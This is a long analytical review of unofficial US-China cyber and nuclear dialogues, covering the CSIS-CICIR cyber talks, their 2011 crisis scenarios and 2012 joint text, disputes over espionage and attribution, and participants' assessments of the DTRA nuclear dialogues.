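The first session took place in Washington in December 2009. The 2012 joint text also dates the series to 2009, but CSIS's page on the fourth meeting gives 2010 (CSIS 2011). The discrepancy hardly matters because the first session was so late in the year. After the first session, the two institutes met in Beijing in spring or summer and in Washington in early winter. The fourth round was in Beijing on 30 and 31 May 2011, the sixth in June 2012 and the eighth in May 2013, which fits a schedule of two a year. Several informal discussions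 took place alongside these rounds.

CICIR hosted the fourth round at its headquarters. The American delegation included academics, technical experts and people from the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. The Chinese delegation included representatives of the foreign ministry, the PLA, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. RAND found that both delegations included more officials over time, and suggested that "Track 1.5" had become the better label. Segal was using that label by 2017. The early agendas covered cooperative security measures, internet governance, sovereignty, the use of force in cyberspace, and norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave.

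### The crisis scenarios of 2011

The dialogue drew the most publicity for two exercises it held in 2011. International Business Times' *U.S. And China Hold Secret Cyber War Games*, ITPro's *US and China stage cyber war simulations* and Army Technology all retold a Guardian report, so they count as one source. ITPro places the first exercise in Beijing in June and the second in Washington in December. The Beijing exercise was probably part of the fourth round, though CSIS dates that round to 30–31 May.

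In Beijing, the organisers asked each side what it would do if it were attacked by a computer virus like Stuxnet, which had damaged computer systems in Iran's nuclear programme. In Washington, they asked each side how it would react if it discovered that the attack had come from the other. ITPro instead reports that the imagined attack came from another country, which may only be a looser description of the same exercise.

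James Lewis of CSIS said that the Beijing exercise went well and the Washington one not so well. He blamed deep Chinese distrust of the United States. He said that Chinese officials worried about American military power and tended to believe that Washington had a grand strategy for preserving its dominance. He also thought that the officials who favoured cooperation had less influence than those who favoured conflict.

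The two questions themselves may explain as much as Chinese attitudes do. A country facing an unknown attacker can describe its emergency procedures and ask for help without revealing much. If the suspected attacker is the other country at the talks, each delegation has to say what evidence would convince it and whether it would retaliate. American officials would not have liked answering that either, and Lewis was describing only the Chinese delegation.

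Army Technology reported that American intelligence agencies and Chinese military officers had secretly conducted "war games". Segal objected to that term in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), writing that the press had described the dialogue's scenarios inaccurately. He said the scenarios were meant to let the two sides discuss how they might respond to certain kinds of cyberattack, and what cooperation and communication they would expect from other countries.

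Segal's correction affects how much one can conclude from the exercises. In a war game, teams make moves against each other and must deal with the results, so organisers can see how people behave under pressure. The participants in 2011 only explained what they thought they would do. Their answers could reveal a misunderstanding, such as one side expecting a phone call that the other did not plan to make, but they were weak evidence of what either government would do in a real crisis.

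The "war games" label may also have done some harm. After the June 2012 round, Segal, in *U.S. and China in Cyberspace*, described a Chinese analyst who seemed to accept everything in American newspapers as true and as the official position of the US government. Participants had cited a story that Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, had admitted to hacking al-Qaeda websites in Yemen, when the State Department had in fact bought advertisements. A reader like that analyst would have taken a headline about secret war games as a Pentagon statement.

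### The joint text of 2012

The joint text followed the sixth round, in June 2012. In *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, Rosenzweig quotes its introduction, where the institutes said they aimed to reduce misperceptions, to make each country's legal authorities and general approach clearer to the other, and to look for areas of cooperation, including confidence-building measures and agreed norms. The text then listed "Areas of General Agreement" and "Unresolved Areas". The institutes also claimed that their agreements had "directly promoted cybersecurity cooperation between the two countries". They had the most reason to make this claim of transfer, and they gave no example in that passage.

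Lemos (2012) gives a fuller account in *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying*, based on a summary of the June meeting and an interview with Segal. The two groups agreed that it was in both countries' interest to restrict the use of programs designed for attack and to cooperate more closely on securing networks. They also acknowledged large obstacles to working together.

As Lemos reports it, the agreement on restraint was about interests and did not amount to a rule. Chinese participants liked to approach the subject as arms control. According to RAND, their questions included what counts as a cyberweapon and whether states should ban weapons that cannot distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Both are hard to answer because the same hidden access to a network can be used for spying or sabotage. John Hamre, the president of CSIS, wrote in *Cyber Standoff* (Hamre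 2012) that both countries would always keep cyberattack tools in reserve for a war with each other. Any restraint the institutes had in mind therefore applied to peacetime.

The institutes found that the two countries had no adequate channel for communicating in a cyberspace emergency. A month earlier, the Associated Press had reported Lewis's explanation that the informal talks were meant partly to establish whom to call in a crisis (Baldor, 2012). In the June round, participants could not even agree on how many hotlines already existed between Washington and Beijing. There were at least two, but from the American point of view they basically didn't work. Segal argued that summoning the other country's ambassador would now be too slow, and that both governments needed to appoint contacts and write procedures in advance. He considered this one of the more manageable problems, but told Lemos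 that China had significant domestic barriers to creating an effective channel.

The two sides agreed most about third-party attackers, an easy subject because neither had to accuse the other of anything. A third state or a terrorist group could route an attack on the United States through Chinese computers and make it look Chinese. Hamre described a nightmare in which a hostile intelligence service blacked out Chicago with an attack launched from China, and he said his Chinese counterparts were just as worried. At a Beijing seminar in August 2012 (Carnegie Endowment, 2012), a Chinese scholar also feared that an outsider could provoke a crisis between the two countries. Another Chinese participant agreed with an American that both countries had vulnerable transport, water and electricity systems.

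The Americans wanted China to crack down on people stealing intellectual property from US companies, while the Chinese wanted the United States to give up some of its control over the internet and stop militarising cyberspace. Segal expected neither side to give ground. Each side also feared that the other would plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in equipment it exported. This shared worry did not produce a remedy, because both were potential culprits.

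The two sides also disagreed about the International Code of Conduct for Information Security, which China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had circulated at the United Nations. American officials generally use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers and networks. The Chinese and Russian term "information security" can also cover information that a government considers dangerous to domestic stability, so Americans saw the code as a defence of censorship. In June 2012, Chinese participants were more aggrieved about the American silence on the code than about press reports linking the United States to Stuxnet. They complained that Washington had said it wanted to work with others on norms and had then ignored the ones they suggested. Segal summed up their question as "Isn't there anything in the International Code that you like?"

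### Why the text set no limits on espionage

Hamre readily admitted that neither country was prepared to give up spying on the other, so a ban on all cyber espionage was out of the question. The Americans wanted to ban only the theft of secrets to help companies, leaving governments free to spy on each other for national security. The Chinese participants understood the distinction, but RAND found that they would not discuss whether commercial espionage was legitimate in a world where states routinely spied for security reasons. Many called instead for mutual trust, by which they meant that the United States should treat China as trustworthy and stop accusing it of cybercrime.

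The narrower ban was unattractive to China because it would have prohibited something that China was accused of doing on a large scale and that the United States said it did not do. Many Chinese told the RAND researchers that they believed the Americans did it too, but had no specific evidence. The researchers could imagine a future in which both countries had enough valuable secrets to gain from a mutual ban, but saw no such bargain at the time. Whatever the United States offered or threatened would have to outweigh what China gained from the theft.

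The distinction would also have had a drawback for the Americans. If spying for national security was acceptable, they could hardly call Chinese hackers' break-in at the US government's personnel agency or theft of material on the F-35 fighter illegitimate. The two governments also define national security differently. Hackers in China broke into the *New York Times* over its reporting on the wealth of Prime Minister Wen Jiabao's family. A ruling party that fears public anger over corruption might well consider such a story a security threat, but no American government would accept that as a justification.

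Some outside observers thought the United States put too much emphasis on industrial espionage. An article on China-US Focus argued that other threats could be far more serious and required China's help. The two presidents reached an agreement on commercial hacking in 2015. By then, the unofficial dialogue had been on hold for most of the previous two years.

### The interruption of 2013 to 2015

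The institutes held the eighth round in May 2013 and the next in Washington in February 2015. RAND attributes the gap to the start and then the collapse of official talks. The two governments opened a cyber working group in 2013, and China withdrew from it in May 2014 when the United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking.

Soon afterwards Chinese officials missed an informal cybersecurity meeting that CSIS held in Washington. The EastWest Institute's *Piin-Fen Kok Weighs in on U.S-China Cyber Relations* summarises Politico's report of 5 June 2014 on the absence. Representatives from more than a dozen governments attended, including from the US State Department, so the meeting was not a round of the CSIS–CICIR dialogue. The word "skips" in Politico's headline implied a protest, but Lewis attributed the absence to a scheduling conflict.

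The timing makes a protest plausible, but Lewis's explanation is plausible too. Officials who handled cyber diplomacy may have been busy, because China's foreign ministry was about to host its own workshop in Beijing on 5 and 6 June, with a United Nations disarmament centre as co-host and participants from more than 25 countries. Lewis believed that the Chinese authorities were angry about other matters, including a speech by Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel and the commemoration of the Tiananmen protests, and did not know how to respond. This evidence does not establish that anyone ordered a boycott.

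China was still talking to Americans about cyber issues. Tom Dukes, the State Department's deputy coordinator for cyber issues, spoke at the Beijing workshop, and the U.S. Embassy Beijing cable *China Uses UN Conference to Promote Its Vision of Cyberspace* (2014) describes the Chinese speeches there. Vice Foreign Minister Li Baodong attacked an unnamed "individual country" for mass surveillance and double standards, a reference to the disclosures by the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden. Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's cyber coordinator, said it was unacceptable to develop cyberweapons first and try to control them later. A vice president of CICIR called the United Nations a critical player on cybersecurity.

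In September, Chinese officials came to Washington for closed-door talks with staff from the State Department and the National Security Council. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the two sides discussed the indictments and that no Pentagon cyber officials took part. In December, the Aspen Institute brought American and Chinese delegations together in Beijing under an arrangement with the Communist Party's training academy. The dialogue covered cybersecurity among many other topics (*U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2014*, 2014).

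This sequence is some evidence against the common argument that unofficial dialogues keep a channel open when governments fall out. Segal made this argument in January 2017, writing that the CSIS–CICIR talks would become even more important if the incoming Trump administration dropped the official ones. But when the official working group stopped in 2014, nine months passed before the institutes met again, and diplomats talked to each other directly in the meantime. CICIR belongs to a Chinese ministry, so its dialogues are exposed to the same quarrels as the ministry.

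### Attribution and other arguments, 2012 to 2017

RAND reviewed the nine rounds up to February 2015 and found that both sides largely held the positions they had arrived with six years earlier. Segal's notes cover the arguments for nearly three more years. Attribution came up repeatedly in the talks.

In June 2012 the difficulty of verifying what governments said about cyber operations was mainly a source of mistrust. Segal observed that a government can deny involvement in an attack, but other governments have difficulty checking whether the denial is true. Promises about future conduct were also hard to check. American officials repeatedly said that Cyber Command, the Pentagon's organisation for operations in cyberspace, was primarily there to defend US networks. The Chinese participants gave at least as much weight to its capabilities as to this stated purpose.

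By 2015 the Chinese side had made clear that it doubted American evidence. RAND thought this was largely because the Chinese could not attribute attacks very well themselves, and noticed that they clearly wanted to improve. Their doubts mattered for military crises because the Obama administration had declared in 2011 that it might answer a serious cyberattack with any necessary means, including military force. That threat is a deterrent if other countries believe the United States can identify an attacker. Otherwise, they are more likely to see it as a pretext for attacking whichever country Washington chooses to blame. The Chinese also asked whether cyberweapons could have an equivalent of taggants, the chemical markers that let investigators trace an explosive to its source.

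By the tenth round, in January 2017, American agencies had blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee and had published a technical report to support the charge. The Chinese participants were not convinced and, like many independent security specialists, found the level of technical detail unimpressive. Their doubts about American evidence were therefore not limited to accusations against China. But Segal also saw a strategic interest in their position, because if the world accepted American evidence against Russia, it would be more inclined to accept American evidence against China the next time.

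One change was that some of the Chinese were now interested in having a neutral third party carry out attribution, an idea discussed in the RAND study. Segal had suggested something related in a September 2015 piece for the National Bureau of Asian Research. A joint team of forensic experts from government, business and universities would investigate an attack on a third country and work out what kinds of information the two governments should share. Beijing had just called the American accusation over the personnel agency "irresponsible and unscientific", and a joint investigation would at least have required it to say what evidence it would accept as scientific.

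Some participants had therefore moved from debating whether anyone can attribute an attack to discussing whom both countries would trust to do it. This was real but slight progress after years of the same argument. Segal reports only "some interest", and he does not mention the idea in his note on the November 2017 round.

*An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, November 2017) describes Chinese participants who still resisted applying existing international law to cyberspace but badly wanted the discussion of rules to continue. A group of government experts at the United Nations had failed to agree on a report that June. The Chinese suggested several ways forward, including a resolution recording what the group had already achieved, a larger forum open to more countries, and a body modelled on the UN committee on outer space. One of them estimated that the group had reached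 "90 or even 95 percent" agreement. They disliked an American plan to work with "likeminded" countries instead, because they thought the word itself would deepen divisions. The Chinese had complained in 2012 that nobody answered their proposed code, but by 2017 they were offering several proposals and feared that the Americans might leave the forum.

Other Chinese concerns faded. Early on, Chinese participants often linked American complaints about hacking to their own complaints about American support for dissidents online. RAND noticed that they did this less as they became more confident that China could cope with the internet's effects on its society. They also stopped suspecting that Cyber Storm, a series of US emergency exercises, was preparation for an American-led cyberwar. In January 2017 they took some pleasure in hearing Americans complain about fake news and foreign interference,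 and some thought Washington might now soften its criticism of Chinese censorship.

The sense of dependence on American technology lasted longer. Chinese participants pointed out that the systems behind their credit cards and airline bookings were in the United States, and recalled that a Microsoft upgrade in 2008 had turned many Chinese screens black. They concluded that a country with so much control over the internet had no grounds for complaining about cyberattacks. RAND notes that they were wrong to assume America controlled the main internet domains because these were headquartered there. Their general point about dependence was still reasonable, and it helps explain why they responded to requests for transparency in 2012 by saying that openness is harder for the weaker side. American participants in the nuclear talks had heard much the same argument.

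The talks made the least progress on military operations, which the Chinese participants would not discuss in November 2017. Some Chinese defence analysts had written about cyber conflict in military journals, and the Americans asked how representative these articles were. The Chinese told them to read official documents such as the white paper on military strategy, which gives no guidance on the subject. Segal reports that the US military was ready to begin with a "gentle agenda" limited to each side's objectives and missions. The Chinese replied that making full use of existing channels would be better. Segal thought they were still angry about the indictments of three and a half years earlier.

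Communication about everyday cybercrime had improved. Chinese participants said in January 2017 that an email link between the two countries' police and security officials had taken almost nine months to set up but had already handled more than 2,000 incidents. Most involved fake websites, security flaws in real ones, and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Such a link is of little use to two militaries that suspect each other of an attack. In November, Segal still found no clear thresholds for retaliation, no means of signalling intentions and no method of controlling escalation.

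The rounds had also become less frequent, with eight in the three and a half years to May 2013 and only three in the next four and a half. Segal's note of November 2017 appears to be the last public account of a round. It is unclear whether the two institutes formally ended the dialogue, let it lapse or continued it without publicity. CICIR remained interested in the format. In September 2019 it and HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, brought together 42 people for the eighth meeting of a similar dialogue with European governments.

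### Other unofficial channels

The EastWest Institute was a non-profit organisation that specialised in private diplomacy. Its *Cyber Detente Between the United States and China* (2012) called for more intensive talks that included more soldiers and business people. It predicted no quick agreement on military measures and recommended starting with civilian ones, such as studying the infrastructure that both countries depended on and bringing China into an existing round-the-clock network of contacts for high-tech crime. Cybersecurity was also on the agenda at the institute's annual security dialogue with the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing, described in *9th U.S.-China High-Level Security Dialogue* (2015). (The embassy cable of 2014 describes this Chinese institute as affiliated with the foreign ministry, which supports Glaser and Saunders against Wheeler's claim that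 it belongs to military intelligence.) In June 2018 the EastWest Institute held a three-way cyber meeting in Beijing with Indian and Chinese partners.

The Chinese partner at that three-way meeting was the China Institute for International Strategic Studies, which has links to the military. In April 2019 the institute and Harvard's Belfer Center held the second meeting of a joint working group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 20 former officials and officers, business people and academics. The Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Cybersecurity Group Explores Mutual Interests, Goals* describes how both sides discussed what their governments and companies would do after a hypothetical third-party attack on critical infrastructure. Similar questions had gone well in Beijing in 2011, and again neither side had to accuse the other. The group also discussed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, theft of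 intellectual property and artificial intelligence. It planned further meetings that August and November, and a joint framework for stability focused on stopping the spread of malicious software.

The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, worked with scholars in Shanghai on cyber threats to nuclear command systems, the networks through which leaders control their nuclear forces. A government that finds an intruder on such a network, and cannot tell whether the intruder means to spy or to sabotage, might feel it has to use its nuclear weapons while it still can. In 2013, participants in the nuclear dialogue tried to write a pledge against attacking these systems, but it was dropped during drafting. A related proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019) called for self-restraint and for further discussion of rules against operations like Stuxnet or the American efforts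 to disable North Korean missiles before launch. It also suggested rules on limiting damage after a cyber weapon has achieved its purpose, for example by designing it to destroy itself.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York, runs a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy, a subject further from war. It began in Washington in March 2019 with ten participants from each country, including representatives of large technology companies. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, has led the American team. Every round ends with a written agreement containing recommendations, which the hosts send to both governments. In the first agreement, which the Committee published, the participants acknowledged that American and Chinese approaches sometimes differ fundamentally, but they still saw room for joint action on matters such as cross-border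 data flows.

These agreements are a more regular record than the CSIS–CICIR dialogue ever produced, but they cover a different kind of problem. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the early rounds covered data, supply chains and internet-connected devices, and the later ones turned to semiconductors, business software and AI. The October 2025 agreement recommends high-level negotiation on tariffs, rare earths and market access (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). Negotiations were already under way when Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the dialogue's final day.

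## Participants' own assessments of what the talks achieved

Everyone who has reviewed the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues at length thought the meetings had been worth holding. Most of these reviewers had organised or taken part in the meetings, so their reviews are most useful where they offer specific evidence or admit a failure.

### Who wrote the reviews

Wheeler's 2014 study had the narrowest remit. Congress had ordered an assessment of China's nuclear weapons programme, and Wheeler had to say what Americans could learn about it from unofficial talks. The study draws on public reports of the series, Chinese experts' own writings and advice from American participants such as Linton Brooks, a retired ambassador. Wheeler's employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had helped to organise the early Beijing rounds. But Wheeler wrote, "What the Chinese choose to conceal, they can," and judged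 the talks' contribution to American understanding "modest and slow".

Santoro and Gromoll published their review in November 2020, eight months after DTRA formally ended the series. DTRA had paid for both the dialogue and the review. Santoro had co-organised the meetings, and Gromoll, a retired State Department official, had attended many of them. They relied mainly on the meeting reports, several of which Santoro had written.

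The volume edited by Roberts followed in December 2020. It grew out of an online workshop that September and contains papers giving the personal views of Roberts, Yao Yunzhu, Li Bin and Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official. Roberts, who had briefly co-organised the dialogue, did not try to get the group to agree on a verdict. Santoro's 2022 paper, written for a network of Asia-Pacific leaders that works to reduce nuclear dangers, again drew mainly on the DTRA series. By then he headed the Pacific Forum, which runs such talks, and the paper argued for reviving them.

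Where the American reviews agree, it is partly because they drew on the same small group of people. Santoro, Gromoll and Brooks all attended Roberts's workshop, as did Christopher Twomey, who had co-written several of the Hawaii reports and commented on Wheeler's draft.

### What the reviewers credit, and where they disagree

Roberts called the dialogue a success that "exceeded expectations" and listed ten achievements. He said the Americans had learned the logic of China's nuclear strategy and which organisations influenced it, and had explained their own strategy. The two sides had countered misperceptions, moved closer on some issues and formed a community with a shared vocabulary. The Americans had also reinforced their government's messages on deterrence and competition. By his account, the talks had informed policy in Washington, partly by testing reactions to possible proposals, and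 in Beijing, by letting experts put events in context for decision-makers. They had also helped new officials learn the subject quickly and helped train a new generation of experts.

Against these Roberts set four disappointments:

- The two sides never reached a shared understanding of what endangers strategic stability and how to reduce those dangers.
- They never developed a realistic and positive picture of their future military relationship.
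- They failed to launch official talks.
- They left many promising topics unexplored.

Most of the achievements are things that participants explained or learned. The disappointments mostly concern joint conclusions or government action, which are harder to get. The claims that the talks informed policy are the exception among the achievements, but Roberts gives no example of a policy that changed, and writes in the same paper that American policy did not adapt to what the meetings revealed.

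Dunn was harsher, arguing that nearly two decades of talks had "done too little" to stop the slide towards confrontation and that participants kept returning to the same complaints without building on earlier meetings. For example, experts from each side gave parallel briefings on missile defence, but nobody followed them up with a joint analysis. Santoro made a similar criticism in 2022, recalling that participants mostly explained their countries' positions and seldom tried to solve a problem except in the tabletop exercises.

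Yao also judged the dialogues "successful and fruitful". She listed six points on which she thought the two sides had reached some consensus, but the American reviews fully support only some of them.

| Yao's point of agreement | What the American reviewers report |
|---|---|
| No first use really does shape China's nuclear force, and the Americans stopped challenging its authenticity | Roberts agrees that the force fits the policy. Santoro and Gromoll say the Americans gave the pledge little weight because nobody could verify it |
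| The American refusal to promise no first use does not amount to a policy of striking first | Most Chinese participants accepted this, but some never did |
| Nuclear weapons matter more in the relationship than they used to | Roberts agrees |
| Both countries have to accept some mutual vulnerability | American participants called it a fact, but their government never answered the question |
| The two countries share wide interests in arms control, non-proliferation and nuclear security | The goals were similar, but the two sides disagreed about sanctions and who was to blame for proliferation |
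| Official talks are necessary | The Americans agreed, and so did many Chinese experts, but Beijing did not |

Yao's list of enduring differences is less controversial. It covers American missile defences in East Asia, the nuclear protection of American allies, the new low-yield American warheads, and the use of force or harsh sanctions against North Korea. She also recalled an early understanding that nuclear weapons would have little or no role in a war over Taiwan. But Roberts recalled that when the two sides discussed the subject in more depth, each believed that it had more at stake and that its threats to escalate would therefore prevail.

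Participants also disagree about who attended the talks. Yao thought almost the whole Chinese nuclear community took part, while Wheeler thought China was reluctant to send its most knowledgeable and best-connected strategists. At the 2020 workshop, the Chinese participants warned against sacrificing something good in pursuit of the best. They valued the unofficial talks for their own sake, and thought the American wish for official ones had hindered them.

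### Evidence for the claimed benefits

**Shared vocabulary** is the best-documented result of the talks. American and Chinese scientists published a joint glossary in 2008, and Chinese participants told Americans several times that this work had made China willing to lead a similar effort among the five recognised nuclear powers. Those five countries later published their own glossary. But Wheeler did not know what standing the 2008 glossary had inside China, and thought its definitions, usually about a sentence long, were too short to explain the concepts adequately.

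Santoro conceded that experts still disagreed about some key terms after the glossary appeared. Four years after its publication, Sethi (2012) wrote in *Can China and The U.S. Speak 'Nuclear'?* that the two countries had no common definition of "deterrence", but this overlooks the glossary. The most disputed term is "strategic stability". Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* divides even the Chinese experts into two schools over its meaning.

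Americans can also change the meaning of a term. Liu Chong, a CICIR researcher who attended the 2020 workshop, described a later dialogue in an article translated in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Americans had long conceded "mutual vulnerability" in private, but a well-known American scholar now said that it covered retaliation with a few warheads, not with dozens or hundreds. Both sides had used the phrase for years without specifying a number of warheads, and the number mattered more as China's arsenal grew.

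**Corrected misperceptions** are harder to establish. The strongest case is the American refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because Yao and the American reviewers independently report that most Chinese participants came to understand it. Santoro and Gromoll's most vivid example, the exchange about attacks on satellites, is evidence only about the people who took part.

American officials failed to reassure China about missile defence. Roberts explains that they kept saying their defences could not stop a large attack, but China planned only a small one, with whatever weapons survived an American first strike. Listeners can also understand an argument without believing it. After a briefing on THAAD, the missile defence system that the United States deployed in South Korea, Chinese participants asked detailed technical questions but remained convinced that the system threatened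 them.

The Americans also remained suspicious after fifteen years of talks. Santoro and Gromoll called China's reasoning about no first use "muddled" and suggested that a wish to weaken American alliances best explained China's interest in an American pledge. Yao presented no first use as a policy with philosophical and cultural roots.

**Early warning of Chinese concerns** has better support. Santoro and Gromoll, who compare the dialogue to a "canary in the cage", say that meeting the same people year after year let them tell when the Chinese were unusually angry or worried. Wheeler gives a specific example of what the Americans learned. Chinese participants argued in a series of presentations that advanced versions of the SM-3, an interceptor carried on US Navy ships, could threaten China's ability to retaliate if the ships sailed close to the American coast. Most of the Americans had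 not appreciated this concern, because the Navy did not routinely expect to station the ships there.

The evidence for **training successors** is thin and one-sided. Roberts counts it as an achievement, but also reports that the number of American experts had not grown and that hardly any new American institutions had taken up the subject in twenty years, while China's group of experts had grown in size and sophistication. The dialogue probably helped, but China was also modernising its arsenal and needed such people anyway. Li Bin, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2011), noted that Chinese nuclear institutions had also built expertise by sending young scientists to study arms control at American universities such as Princeton, MIT and Stanford. None of the reviews names a junior participant in the DTRA series who later became influential, or counts how many stayed in the field.

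The Americans probably valued **insight into debates inside China** most. The main example is the 2008 disclosure about the review of no first use, and Roberts cites a 2016 chapter by Pan Zhenqiang, a Chinese author, to support it. Some Chinese participants also thought the pledge might not hold if China's nuclear forces came under conventional attack, and some asked whether it applied to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China.

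Wheeler was confident that debates took place within government but thought it difficult, "perhaps impossible", to tell how closely the disagreements in the talks matched them. Americans also needed time to find out whether an unfamiliar remark reflected a change of policy or one person's opinion.

People outside the DTRA series were less impressed. In *Chickens Talking With Ducks*, Kulacki wrote in 2011 that the talks were "going nowhere". After more than a decade, the two sides could not get past declaratory policy, meaning what each country says about when it would use nuclear weapons. The Americans discounted no first use, and the Chinese resented this. Kulacki was not neutral, since the Union of Concerned Scientists employed him to run its own workshops with Chinese experts. His judgment was too sweeping, because the Americans had by then learned of the 2008 review and of China's worry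 about the SM-3. But Santoro and Gromoll confirm that the argument about no first use never ended.

Kulacki also thought the lack of progress left room for bad information. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Quacks and Clucks* traced one inflated estimate of China's arsenal to personal blogs, including a post in which a Chinese student abroad asked whether the number could really be 2,350. The dialogue's participants would have known the estimate was too high, but they could not give the public a reliable number because China would not disclose one. Sethi quotes a White House official on East Asia who still called Chinese nuclear strategy "a black box" in 2009, five years into the dialogue.

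### Who gained more

Some American experts believe that China gained more from the talks than the United States did. The Americans explained their policies and weapons programmes in far more detail than the Chinese did. Santoro and Gromoll describe the discussions of missile defence as closer to an American monologue, in which the Chinese kept asking for more technical information and deflected questions about their own programme. Roberts also reports a complaint that the talks taught Chinese experts to criticise American policy more effectively.

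Santoro and Gromoll reply that most of what the Americans said was already public. China could read the Nuclear Posture Review without attending a meeting, whereas Americans had no comparable Chinese literature. So although China may have received more information, the Americans received information that was harder to get elsewhere. The two presentations Yao found most memorable give this some support. In one, Americans explained how the United States and Russia verify their arms control agreements. In the other, Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, gave a detailed account of the modernisation of the country's arsenal, of a kind the Americans could hardly have found in print.

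The same reviewers weaken this reply by saying that the dialogue was valuable because Americans could explain documents that the Chinese often misread. If the explanations were valuable, the Chinese learned more than they could have by reading. But the Americans wanted them to learn it, and the United States benefits too, because a Chinese expert who understands the Nuclear Posture Review correctly is less likely to give Beijing a false alarm. Counting disclosures as gains for one side and losses for the other makes sense for military secrets, but nobody in these reviews alleges that the Americans gave any away.

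Santoro and Gromoll say the Chinese disclosures were significant, but how significant they were depends on what American intelligence already knew, which the public reviews do not discuss. In 2022 Santoro repeated that the talks were a "win-win" and added that sponsors in both countries would need to know this for the dialogues to resume. He may well be right, but he was also arguing for funding.

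### The nuclear build-up

For years Chinese participants assured the Americans that China would not seek parity, meaning an arsenal as large as America's. In 2016 they spoke of "asymmetric strategic stability", which the Pacific Forum (2016) understood as a way of repeating that assurance. In December 2020 Li Bin wrote that China had no plan to reach parity. In June 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that China was building more than 100 missile silos in its western desert. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and projects that it will reach 1,000 by 2030.

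Taken literally, the assurance still holds, because 1,000 warheads would be far fewer than the United States has. But the Americans had also heard that Party leaders preferred better weapons to many more of them and that China needed only a "lean and effective" force, and those statements are much harder to reconcile with the build-up.

The Chinese had also given warnings. In September 2012 a group of mostly younger American specialists visited Beijing for CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues. Some of the experts they met said China would not seek parity, and others said it would not accept a ceiling on its forces. In 2017, during the argument over THAAD, Chinese participants in the DTRA series said they might have to build up in response. Several said that China, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford an arms race. By November 2020 Santoro and Gromoll had concluded that China's idea of a minimum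 force was "on a sliding scale".

None of the reviews offers evidence that Chinese participants knew of a planned build-up and hid it. The record is more consistent with leaders changing the policy without consulting them, or without listening to them. Roberts had noticed that by 2018 the leadership was ignoring its experts' advice about official talks. In December 2020, before the silos became public, he asked whether China's leaders had chosen "a different nuclear course". He pointed to Xi Jinping's promises in 2016 and 2017 of a "great rise in strategic capabilities", and to a 2019 forecast by American military intelligence that the arsenal would grow faster. If the policy changed in those years, participants were by then losing the chance to learn of it through the dialogue, since the last Beijing round took place in 2017 and the Rocket Force sent nobody to Hawaii in 2019.

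This explanation does not entirely clear the Chinese government. The government could have misled foreigners through experts who believed what they were saying, and the available evidence does not rule that out.

The Americans learned more about Chinese reasoning than about Chinese plans. They had heard that the arsenal would grow if American defences did, from which they could infer the likely direction of change but not its scale or timing. The assurance about Taiwan that The Japan Times (2024) reported from the Shanghai meeting calls for similar caution, because the Chinese scholars who gave it may have been sincere but would not be making the decision.

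### What it would take to know

The reviewers disagree about what the dialogue was for. Roberts wrote that it began without clearly defined objectives, beyond Rumsfeld's vague idea of "demystification". Santoro and Gromoll wrote that the main American objective was to prepare for official talks. The dialogue did well by Roberts's standard but failed by theirs. Organisers who can choose the standard afterwards will usually find one that their project has met.

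No one set up a comparison either, but the 2012 visit to Beijing provides a rough one. In a single trip, the visitors heard about China's distrust of missile defence, possible conditions on no first use and refusal to accept a ceiling, which also all came up in the DTRA series. This suggests that Americans could have learned China's main positions for much less than $5 million. The comparison is imperfect because some of the Chinese participants had attended the longer series, and Brooks and Santoro were advising the visitors. A short visit also could not have shown how Chinese views changed from year to year.

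Santoro thought the question of the talks' real impact was unanswerable because they never led to official dialogue, and he could not tell whether they had brought it any closer. Yet in the same paper he was sure that neither side had benefited more than the other. The two claims are compatible only if "benefit" means the information each side received, regardless of how it was used.

Better records would answer at least part of the question. Officials could write down what they believed about Chinese policy before each round, and again after the briefing that followed. Organisers could record each delegation's predictions and check them a few years later. Historians would need the unpublished meeting reports, the names of the officials who received them, and the drafts of any policy they might have influenced. In 2014, Wheeler proposed a modest start, an informal forum where American participants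 and officials would track which ideas led to government action. For the Chinese side, researchers would need the reports that Chinese participants sent to their own ministries and to the PLA, and none of the American reviewers cites one.

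## What governments did afterwards

Most of the people who reviewed the talks had taken part in them. Official acts are firmer evidence than their reviews, because governments announce them and anyone can check the dates. The talks are more likely to have influenced an act if experts had discussed the idea first and carried it into government, and if an ordinary reason, such as a coming summit or a threat, doesn't explain the decision equally well.

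### Promises of nuclear talks, 1991 to 2008

American and Chinese leaders promised official nuclear talks well before the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues started. Roberts describes a 1997 summit at which Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, which China was then reluctant to begin. Later in the same paper, Roberts lists three false starts, after agreements in 1991, 1996 and 2006, but not 1997. The 1996 and 1997 agreements are probably the same one. The 1991 date is harder to explain, because Washington cut off military contacts after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and resumed them only in 1993, according to *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a history written for Congress. Diplomats could still have made such a promise, though.

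Whichever dates are right, the idea of official talks did not come from the Beijing dialogue, which first met in 2004. If anything, the failure of official talks led to the unofficial ones. After China declined to follow up on the 1997 summit, the Council on Foreign Relations formed a study group on China and nuclear weapons. Its 2000 report, which Roberts co-wrote, recommended deeper dialogue, and the experts' roundtable in Beijing followed two years later.

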